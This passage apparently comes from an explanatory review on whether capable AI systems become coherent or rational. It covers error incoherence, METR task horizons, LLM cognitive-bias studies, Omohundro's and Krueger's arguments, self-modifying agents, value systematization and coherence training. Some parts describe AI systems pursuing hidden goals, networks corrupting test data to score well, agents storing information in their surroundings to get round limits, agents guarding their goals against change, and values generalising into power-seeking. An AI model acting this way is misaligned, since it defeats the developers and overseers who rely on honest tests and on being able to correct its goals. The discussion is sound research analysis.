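But they defended the main argument. They replied that developers already work hard to reduce total error, so the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. If those failures are mostly variance, a model that pursues an unintended goal is less likely to pursue the same one in every copy or over a long period. They added that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted.

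That reply works only if the tests include situations where the hidden goal would change what the model does. In training, the agent that learned to run to the right instead of towards the coin would mostly have failed through random slips, so its error incoherence could have been close to 1. The bias showed only after Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. A low measured bias is therefore weak evidence about a model's goals in untested situations.

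### Longer tasks and newer models

Since summer 2025, models have become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's January 2026 table gave about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

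Suppose a task involves one decision a minute and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that completes half of all 3.5-hour tasks leaves a mistake uncorrected in about 0.33% of its decisions, and one that completes half of all 16-hour tasks does so in only about 0.07%. The newer model therefore either makes less than a quarter as many mistakes per decision or corrects a larger share of them. This counts against the broad version of Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture, because a model that increasingly undermined itself as it became more capable would struggle to finish such long tasks.

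METR's task length doesn't show whether the remaining failures are random or systematic. A model with a 50% chance of completing each 16-hour task has an error incoherence of 0.5, while a model that always completes half of the tasks and always fails the other half has an error incoherence of 0. METR would report the same task length for both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run each task many times, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of Hägele and colleagues' experiment on models of this generation.

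### Reasoning budgets and cognitive biases

Cognitive biases such as anchoring shift answers in a predictable direction, so averaging repeated answers doesn't remove them. More reasoning might, because psychologists often attribute these biases to fast, intuitive judgement, which careful thought can override. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether the same is true of language models.

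The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a plain version and a version meant to trigger the bias, for example by mentioning an irrelevant number before asking for an estimate. Models answered on a numbered scale. The bias score is the change in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the scale's range, so a move from 5 to 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 11 scores 0.16. A positive score means the model's answers moved in the same direction as people's typically do.

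Kraishan compared reasoning models from four families with similar non-reasoning models, or with the same model with its reasoning turned off. The reasoning models were no less biased. Their bias scores, ignoring direction, were 0.031 higher on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.157). Within each reasoning model, biases didn't reliably shrink as it reasoned for longer.

However, the models reasoned much less than the budgets allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 and GPT-5.1 only 118. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest limit, but neither averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. The study therefore suggests that a little extra reasoning doesn't remove these biases, but it didn't test very long reasoning.

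Only anchoring was in the same direction as the human bias, with an average score of 0.16. Framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes as gains or losses, was in the opposite direction (−0.34). An instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect.

The largest average score was −0.59, for loss aversion, but it varied so much between scenarios that it was not statistically reliable. Kraishan counts a shift in either direction as bias, reasoning that both versions of a scenario should get the same answer. But Kraishan also says an agent maximising its expected gains would shift in the same direction as the models did in the loss-aversion scenarios. If so, the two versions should get different answers, and the largest "bias" in the study may not be a mistake.

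### When a model recognises the experiment

Language models have usually been trained on descriptions of famous psychology experiments, including their results. This can hide a bias, because a model may have memorised the right answer to a textbook problem and still make the usual mistake on an unfamiliar one. It can also create a bias, if the model repeats the answer that participants in the experiment are known for. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the test or something very like it was in the training data.

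Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these possibilities by varying the prompt in two ways. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and it used either the textbook version or a similar one with invented content. One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which participants had to say which of three lines matched another line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors about a third of the time.

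Here are the results for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Effect | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformity | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% | about 37% |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0.35 |

An anchoring score of 0 means the irrelevant number had no effect, and a score near 1 means the model roughly repeated it. The framing score is how much more often the model chose a guaranteed outcome when the prompt described gains instead of losses. The sunk-cost score is how much more often the model continued a failing project when the prompt mentioned past investment.

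Conformity and the framing effect both appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some of the conforming answers, the model gave the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. The framing effect was stronger with invented content, which suggests that the model wasn't just repeating a memorised result. But we can't be sure that the model recognised the experiment, because it may have taken the name as an instruction to behave like a participant. Bose proposes testing this by giving the wrong name, but hasn't yet done so.

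The irrelevant number did not affect the model's answers about familiar facts, but its answers about invented quantities were close to that number. A test that used only familiar facts would have missed this anchoring. Bose notes that using the number may be reasonable for invented quantities, since the prompt contained no other information about them. To show that the anchoring is a bias, researchers would need questions that the model can answer only roughly without the number.

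Sunk cost never had a noticeable effect, even when Bose also told the model to be agreeable or sceptical. But the prompt made the right decision fairly easy, because it said that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective.

Memory seems to matter more in Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the experiment and told the model to be agreeable, it conformed 46% of the time when the task used the textbook lines, but only 4% of the time when it used invented symbols. Using only the textbook version would have greatly overestimated how much the model goes along with groups.

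Bose ran only the conformity test on several models, so the other results may be specific to GPT-OSS-120B. When the experiment wasn't named, GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no framing effect, while Kraishan's models showed a reversed one. The two studies used different models and scenarios, so we can't tell which difference explains the discrepancy.

### Biases that appear during a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents that answered questions by searching small collections of documents. They invented the facts in these documents, which reduced the risk of contamination. In the anchoring experiment, the first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They changed only the order of the two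 documents that supported an answer.

In Xiao and Yu's tests of agents that searched for evidence, putting the misleading document first increased the share of runs with wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models when the prompt contained the full text of all the evidence. The comparison isn't exact, because the searching agents could make only three searches or document openings before answering.

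The two models went wrong in different ways. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the correct document and in 43% of the 142 where it didn't, so reading more would probably have helped it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

Another experiment tested for something like the sunk cost effect. Each agent started with a record of ten steps of work, which had either led to a dead end or been neutral. Opus 5 was 15 percentage points less likely to change its strategy after the dead end than after the neutral record, and Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely. Describing the work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. In people, the sunk cost effect is often associated with personal responsibility for the earlier decision,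 so the agents may have been continuing the pattern in the text instead. Either way, the absence of a sunk cost effect in Bose's one-off questions doesn't guarantee that an agent will abandon a dead end.

Whether such errors look random or systematic can depend on what changes between attempts. Suppose an agent reads two documents, one of them misleading, and always believes the first. If the misleading document comes first in every attempt, the agent always gives the same wrong answer, and its error incoherence is 0. If a program shuffles the documents before each attempt, the same rule makes the agent wrong half the time, and its error incoherence is 0.5.

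Hägele and colleagues varied the example questions in their GPQA and MMLU prompts as well as the random seed, so some of the variance they measured may have come from the models' predictable reactions to those examples. Researchers could separate these reactions from random variation by repeating each question with an identical prompt, then changing one feature of the prompt at a time. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce the errors that vary under an identical prompt. Errors that follow a particular feature, such as the order of the documents, could be reduced by changing that feature.

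## Would a capable system correct its own irrationality?

Researchers correct a model's errors from outside when they average its answers or shuffle its documents. A capable enough system might find and remove its own errors, and the irrationality that training leaves behind would then be temporary.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will want to be rational. He summarised the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture. The argument starts with any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Some of those actions change the system itself. A chess program that speeds up its search plays better in every later game, so it has a reason to look for such improvements, as does a system with almost any other goal.

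A system could improve itself by removing its inconsistencies. Omohundro gives the example of an agent with circular preferences among three cities, which wastes time and energy driving between them. Evolution and markets put pressure on such a cycle only if competitors are already exploiting it. A system that can examine its own structure could look for every weakness, including those nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects it to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and so to end up close to an expected-utility maximiser.

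Selection may never remove the cycle of the collector who loses an average of 0.0003 per decision to a dealer, because the loss is so small. She might still gain by removing it herself. If she could do so for a single payment of 1, she would recover the payment after about 3,300 decisions. But if staying consistent cost her more than 0.0003 per decision, she would do better to keep the cycle.

### A learner that leaves its test data alone

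David Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, uses "convergent rationality thesis" for the claim that systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent. He suspects the strong version is wrong. Omohundro's argument assumes a system that already has a goal, can foresee the effects of changing itself, and judges those effects by the goal. A system without these abilities may never start correcting its own irrationality.

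Krueger's example is an ordinary supervised learner, a network that learns from labelled examples. Suppose it sorts photographs of dogs and wolves, and enough of them are blurred that no classifier could get more than 90% of the whole set right. If someone replaced the test set with photographs of dogs only, the network could answer "dog" every time and score 100%. An agent that wanted accuracy above all would therefore try to change the test set. In his experience as a machine-learning researcher, typical networks don't seem to do this even when they have the opportunity.

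Krueger's observation is thin evidence, because when a reader asked for an example, he cited unpublished work and a related experiment. But it is plausible given how gradient descent works. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if the weights changed and the examples stayed the same, so it leaves out any effect the network's answers have on later examples, however large the network is.

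One could reply that the network isn't irrational, because accuracy is its developers' goal and not its own. Krueger allows for this reading, in which the network is indifferent to the strategy. Either way, it can become much better at sorting photographs without becoming more like an agent that pursues accuracy by every available means.

Krueger compares this limit on self-improvement to counting. Adding 1 over and over never gets from a finite number to an infinite one, although mathematicians can keep adding 1 if they start from infinity. Similarly, repeated self-improvement might bring an agent up to some level of rationality but never past it. The analogy is loose, since he doubts that rationality is a single scale.

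Krueger mentions that other forces, such as random changes combined with evolution-like pressure, might push a system past such a limit. If developers trained 1,000 networks and kept whichever scored best, a network that happened to corrupt its test data would be selected, even if no network was trying to do so. A system can also get round a limit without changing itself. Krueger recalls a learning agent without memory that stored information in its surroundings, and a reader recalls a simulated robot that used the position of its arms in the same way.

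### Which faults would survive

An agent that can improve itself should be good at removing faults that it can detect and that harm it by its own standards. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gives almost perfectly coherent forecasts when all the related questions are in one prompt. An agent built on it could try to avoid Dutch books by collecting its forecasts and checking them together before acting on any of them.

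An agent can't repair a fault it can't recognise. A commenter on Krueger's post imagines an agent that is rational except that its designers made it certain that 51 is prime. Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1, so no evidence will change the agent's mind, not even the fact that 3 × 17 = 51. The commenter argues that the fault would still disappear if the agent built a successor. The agent would see no need to program the belief in, because it would expect any good reasoner to work out that 51 is prime. The successor would then work out that it isn't. This depends on the agent not testing the successor on small primes, because it would mistake the right answer for a bug.

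Some faults would take more effort to find or fix than they are worth. To make sure that 100 yes-or-no beliefs are fully coherent, an agent might have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers, or about 10³⁰. Faster hardware would let it check only a few more beliefs, because each extra belief doubles the number of combinations. Omohundro's exception for faults that take too much effort to correct therefore covers many of them.

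Other dispositions look like faults to an observer but not to the agent. For example, an agent that cares only about the next hour could spend a few minutes rewriting itself to care about the whole year. This would lose it 2 units of value now and gain it an extra 1,000 next month. By its present standards, the rewrite loses 2 and gains nothing, so the agent stays short-sighted.

An agent that cares only about the next hour may still have a reason to change itself in another way. At noon it cares about what happens before 1:00, but at 12:30 it will care about what happens before 1:30. Suppose that at 12:30 it will have to choose between 3 units at 12:50 and 10 units at 1:20. At noon only the 3 units matter to it, but at 12:30 it would choose the 10. At noon it will therefore want to rewrite itself to keep caring only about what happens before 1:00. This would make its choices consistent over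 time but leave it with 7 fewer units. Another commenter similarly expects a short-sighted agent to build successors that care only about the first hour of their existence. Krueger adds that an agent that considers only its current decision probably wouldn't build successors, except by accident.

Newcomb's problem shows a similar limit. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects, so it takes both boxes once the predictor has filled them. If the predictor will examine the agent tomorrow, it does better to turn itself into a one-boxer today, because the change will affect what he puts in the box. If he examined it yesterday, changing now can't affect the box, so the agent has no reason to become a one-boxer for that prediction. It would gain from every prediction only if it had been a one-boxer all along.

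An agent might even adopt a disposition that looks irrational. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of retaliation. Suppose a thief could take 10 units from an agent, and punishing him would use up another 15. The thief expects the agent not to punish him. But if the agent visibly changes its values so that it will punish any theft, however many units that takes, the thief has a reason not to steal.

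This matters to developers who hope to control an AI by making it short-sighted or restricting the hypotheses it can consider. The commenter who described the short-sighted agent knew of no safe, useful irrationality that would last in a system able to change itself or build successors.

### When an imperfect agent edits itself

Omohundro's argument also assumes that the agent repairs itself competently. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself, provided it foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this guarantee fails if the agent makes even small mistakes when choosing actions.

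At each step, the agent acts and chooses the policy it will follow at the next step. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step. A reward n steps in the future is worth γⁿ times as much to it as the same reward now, where γ is less than 1, so the most it can expect in total is 1/(1 − γ). An ε-optimiser is an agent whose choice gives an expected discounted total within ε of the best possible.

Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1. The most the agent can expect is then 10, and its mistakes cost at most 1% of that. Now imagine an edit that makes the agent useless from step 45 onwards. At step 45, this loses everything it could still earn, which is worth 10. Seen from step 1, the same loss is worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097. Since that is less than 0.1, an ε-optimiser may make the edit. In general, the expected loss at step t can be as large as

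ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ):

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 45 | 10 |

An agent that can't edit itself has to decide afresh at step 45, when the loss is immediate, and in this model its mistake still loses it at most 0.1. The agent that edited itself no longer has the policy that would have made that decision. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ at 0.99 and mistakes that again lose 1% of the maximum, a self-editing agent could lose everything by about step 460 instead of step 45.

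Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, set of beliefs or discount rate. These agents lose some value, but the loss doesn't grow, because they never accept an edit that looks harmful by their own standards. If γ is 0.9 and the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, the loss is never more than 0.2. But an agent that protects its utility function from changes also keeps the error in it.

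The results describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do this badly. Their agent can rewrite itself completely at any step, nobody corrects it, and its utility function doesn't penalise self-modification. The theorem also guarantees the agent's competence only at the start. If the agent's choices stayed within ε of the best at every later step, the loss could never exceed ε. The theorem therefore shows that an agent's good judgement can deteriorate, but doesn't show that it usually does. An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to edit itself, though Tětek and colleagues point out that the same errors would affect its reasoning about them.

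### Would reflection turn many values into one?

An agent with several conflicting values has to decide which to change. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent could systematise its values by coming to treat them as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone with many separate worries about the harm people do to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. Utilitarians go further and reduce most of their moral intuitions to a concern for welfare.

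Ngo thinks this process balances simplicity against conservatism, by which he means keeping existing values and goals. Utilitarians care more about simplicity than most people do, and so accept conclusions that others reject. People systematise much less outside morality. For example, few try to derive their taste in food from a principle.

Training might have a similar effect on AI. Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and they sometimes start to generalise well long after their training error has stopped falling, which researchers call "grokking". A model might also reason about how to trade off its goals in a new situation, and further training could build those conclusions into its weights. Ngo worries that a model which values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these into the goal of gaining power over the world. A model that values obedience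 and human morality might instead come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. He expects such changes to be hard to predict or detect.

Values can also become narrower. If an AI learns to value acquiring resources and is then trained only in settings where money is the sole resource, it may come to value money alone. Ngo calls this value concretisation. He also expects early human-level AI to be more conservative than people, because larger networks have less need for simplicity. His account remains a hypothesis, since he gives no example of a network systematising its values. His closest example is grokking, which concerns what a network learns about its task rather than its values.

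An agent can be consistent without simplifying its values, as long as the weights it gives them are fixed. The woman in the example pays £5 each time a message changes how much weight she gives friendship. That gives her a reason to fix her weights, but not to replace her three values with one.

In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) argues against assuming that a capable AI will have one fixed goal. A "wrapper-mind" is a general problem-solver attached to a goal that never changes. nostalgebraist accepts that such a mind would protect its goal, as Omohundro argues, but objects that this doesn't explain why a mind would have that structure. People are a counterexample, since they are intelligent and often revise what they want.

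A common reply is that an agent can start without a stable goal and still have reason to adopt one. If it keeps building a wall one week and tearing it down the next, its earlier and later selves could both do better by settling on a lasting compromise. Agents with stable goals also get more done, so they may gain more influence than agents whose goals keep changing.

Thane Ruthenis (2022), in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, argues from how the training process selects agents. If an agent has any goal other than R, the score that training rewards, that goal will distract it in some situation and lower its score. Ruthenis concludes that training in sufficiently diverse environments would have to produce an agent that pursues R.

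A critic in the comments on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* replies that a clever agent could care about something that merely correlates with R and still do as well in training as an agent that cares about R itself, so the optimiser would have no basis for favouring either. The critic also denies that a fixed goal is a natural structure for a mind. Ruthenis's argument seems most convincing for goals that often interfere with the task, since training may never remove a side goal that barely lowers the average score.

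### Training a model to be coherent

Developers can also try to train away faults that a system can't recognise or has no reason to fix. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing a model on invented problems and penalising it for inconsistency. This requires no human feedback or known correct answers, because the test only checks whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

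He describes three penalties, each based on a theorem that behaviour passes the test if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it. The first, for incoherent probabilities, is the sure profit a trader could make from a Dutch book. The second applies to purchases. Suppose a shopper has £10 a week. In the first week tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and she buys 2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee. In the second week the prices are reversed, and she buys 4 of tea and 2 of coffee. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other. The penalty is 0.2, because the contradiction disappears only if we assume she wastes a fifth of her budget. The third penalty measures how far a series of investments is from fitting a single set of probabilities and a single utility function.

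Andrews would also count inconsistencies that come from rewording a question. The method could therefore penalise a model for ranking two hills differently when the question is formal than when it is chatty, whereas ordinary pretraining does not.

Andrews hasn't trained a model with his penalties, but he cites evidence that training can improve coherence. In a study by Chandak and colleagues, reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes made a model's probabilities less exploitable, although the reward didn't target consistency. Since coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, Andrews presents his penalties as an addition to other training signals.

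Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained models and tested whether the improvement carried over to new situations. They turned cases from 20 public datasets, on subjects such as medicine, finance and education, into decisions with two options. In one case, the model has to decide whether to offer support to a student who has passed none of nine courses. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. If the chance of dropping out is p, the average penalty is 100(1 − p) for offering support and 1,000p for doing nothing. These are equal when p is about 9%, so the model should offer support if it thinks p is higher.

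The six models had up to 12 billion parameters. Before training, when they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. The probabilities also shifted when the prompt mentioned costs, although the costs were not evidence about the student.

Yamin and colleagues created the training examples by first asking each model for its probability without mentioning costs. They then trained it to keep that probability and take the action that followed from it. Some versions gave only the answer, while others worked through the calculation. They kept five datasets out of training entirely. They also described the costs in eight ways, for example as an insurance premium, a bet or a guaranteed payment, and left two of these out of each training run.

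The ability to choose the right action carried over well to new subjects. Of the six models that gave only the answer, five had error rates on unfamiliar datasets within 3 percentage points of their rates on familiar ones, and the sixth made fewer errors on the unfamiliar datasets. These models had more trouble with new ways of describing the costs, and still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions when training had included no description of a similar type.

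Training models to work through the calculation helped more. Three of these models made mistakes in fewer than 2% of decisions on familiar types of description. But on unfamiliar types, three models did worse than they had before training, when the researchers had only asked them to reason step by step. The models seem to have tied the rule partly to particular formats.

Keeping the probability steady showed the opposite pattern. In the models that gave only the answer, the probability shifted hardly any more with new descriptions of the costs, but two to three times as much with new subjects. Even then, it shifted less than it had before training.

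A model should sometimes decline to choose because it lacks information. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half the cases. Before training, models that answered directly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five. But the models that learned to spot missing costs were worse at making decisions when both costs were present. Using one model to check for missing information and another to decide mostly gave the best results, and was right in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models.

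This training makes a model's actions fit its beliefs, but it doesn't make the beliefs accurate. A model that gave the failing student a 2% chance of dropping out would learn to withhold support, and that choice would be coherent. The training also doesn't make the goals good, since whoever writes the prompt decides how bad each outcome is. Coherence can make a harmful goal more dangerous. By Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula, an agent that applied twice as much of its capability coherently would achieve twice as much of whatever it was aiming for.
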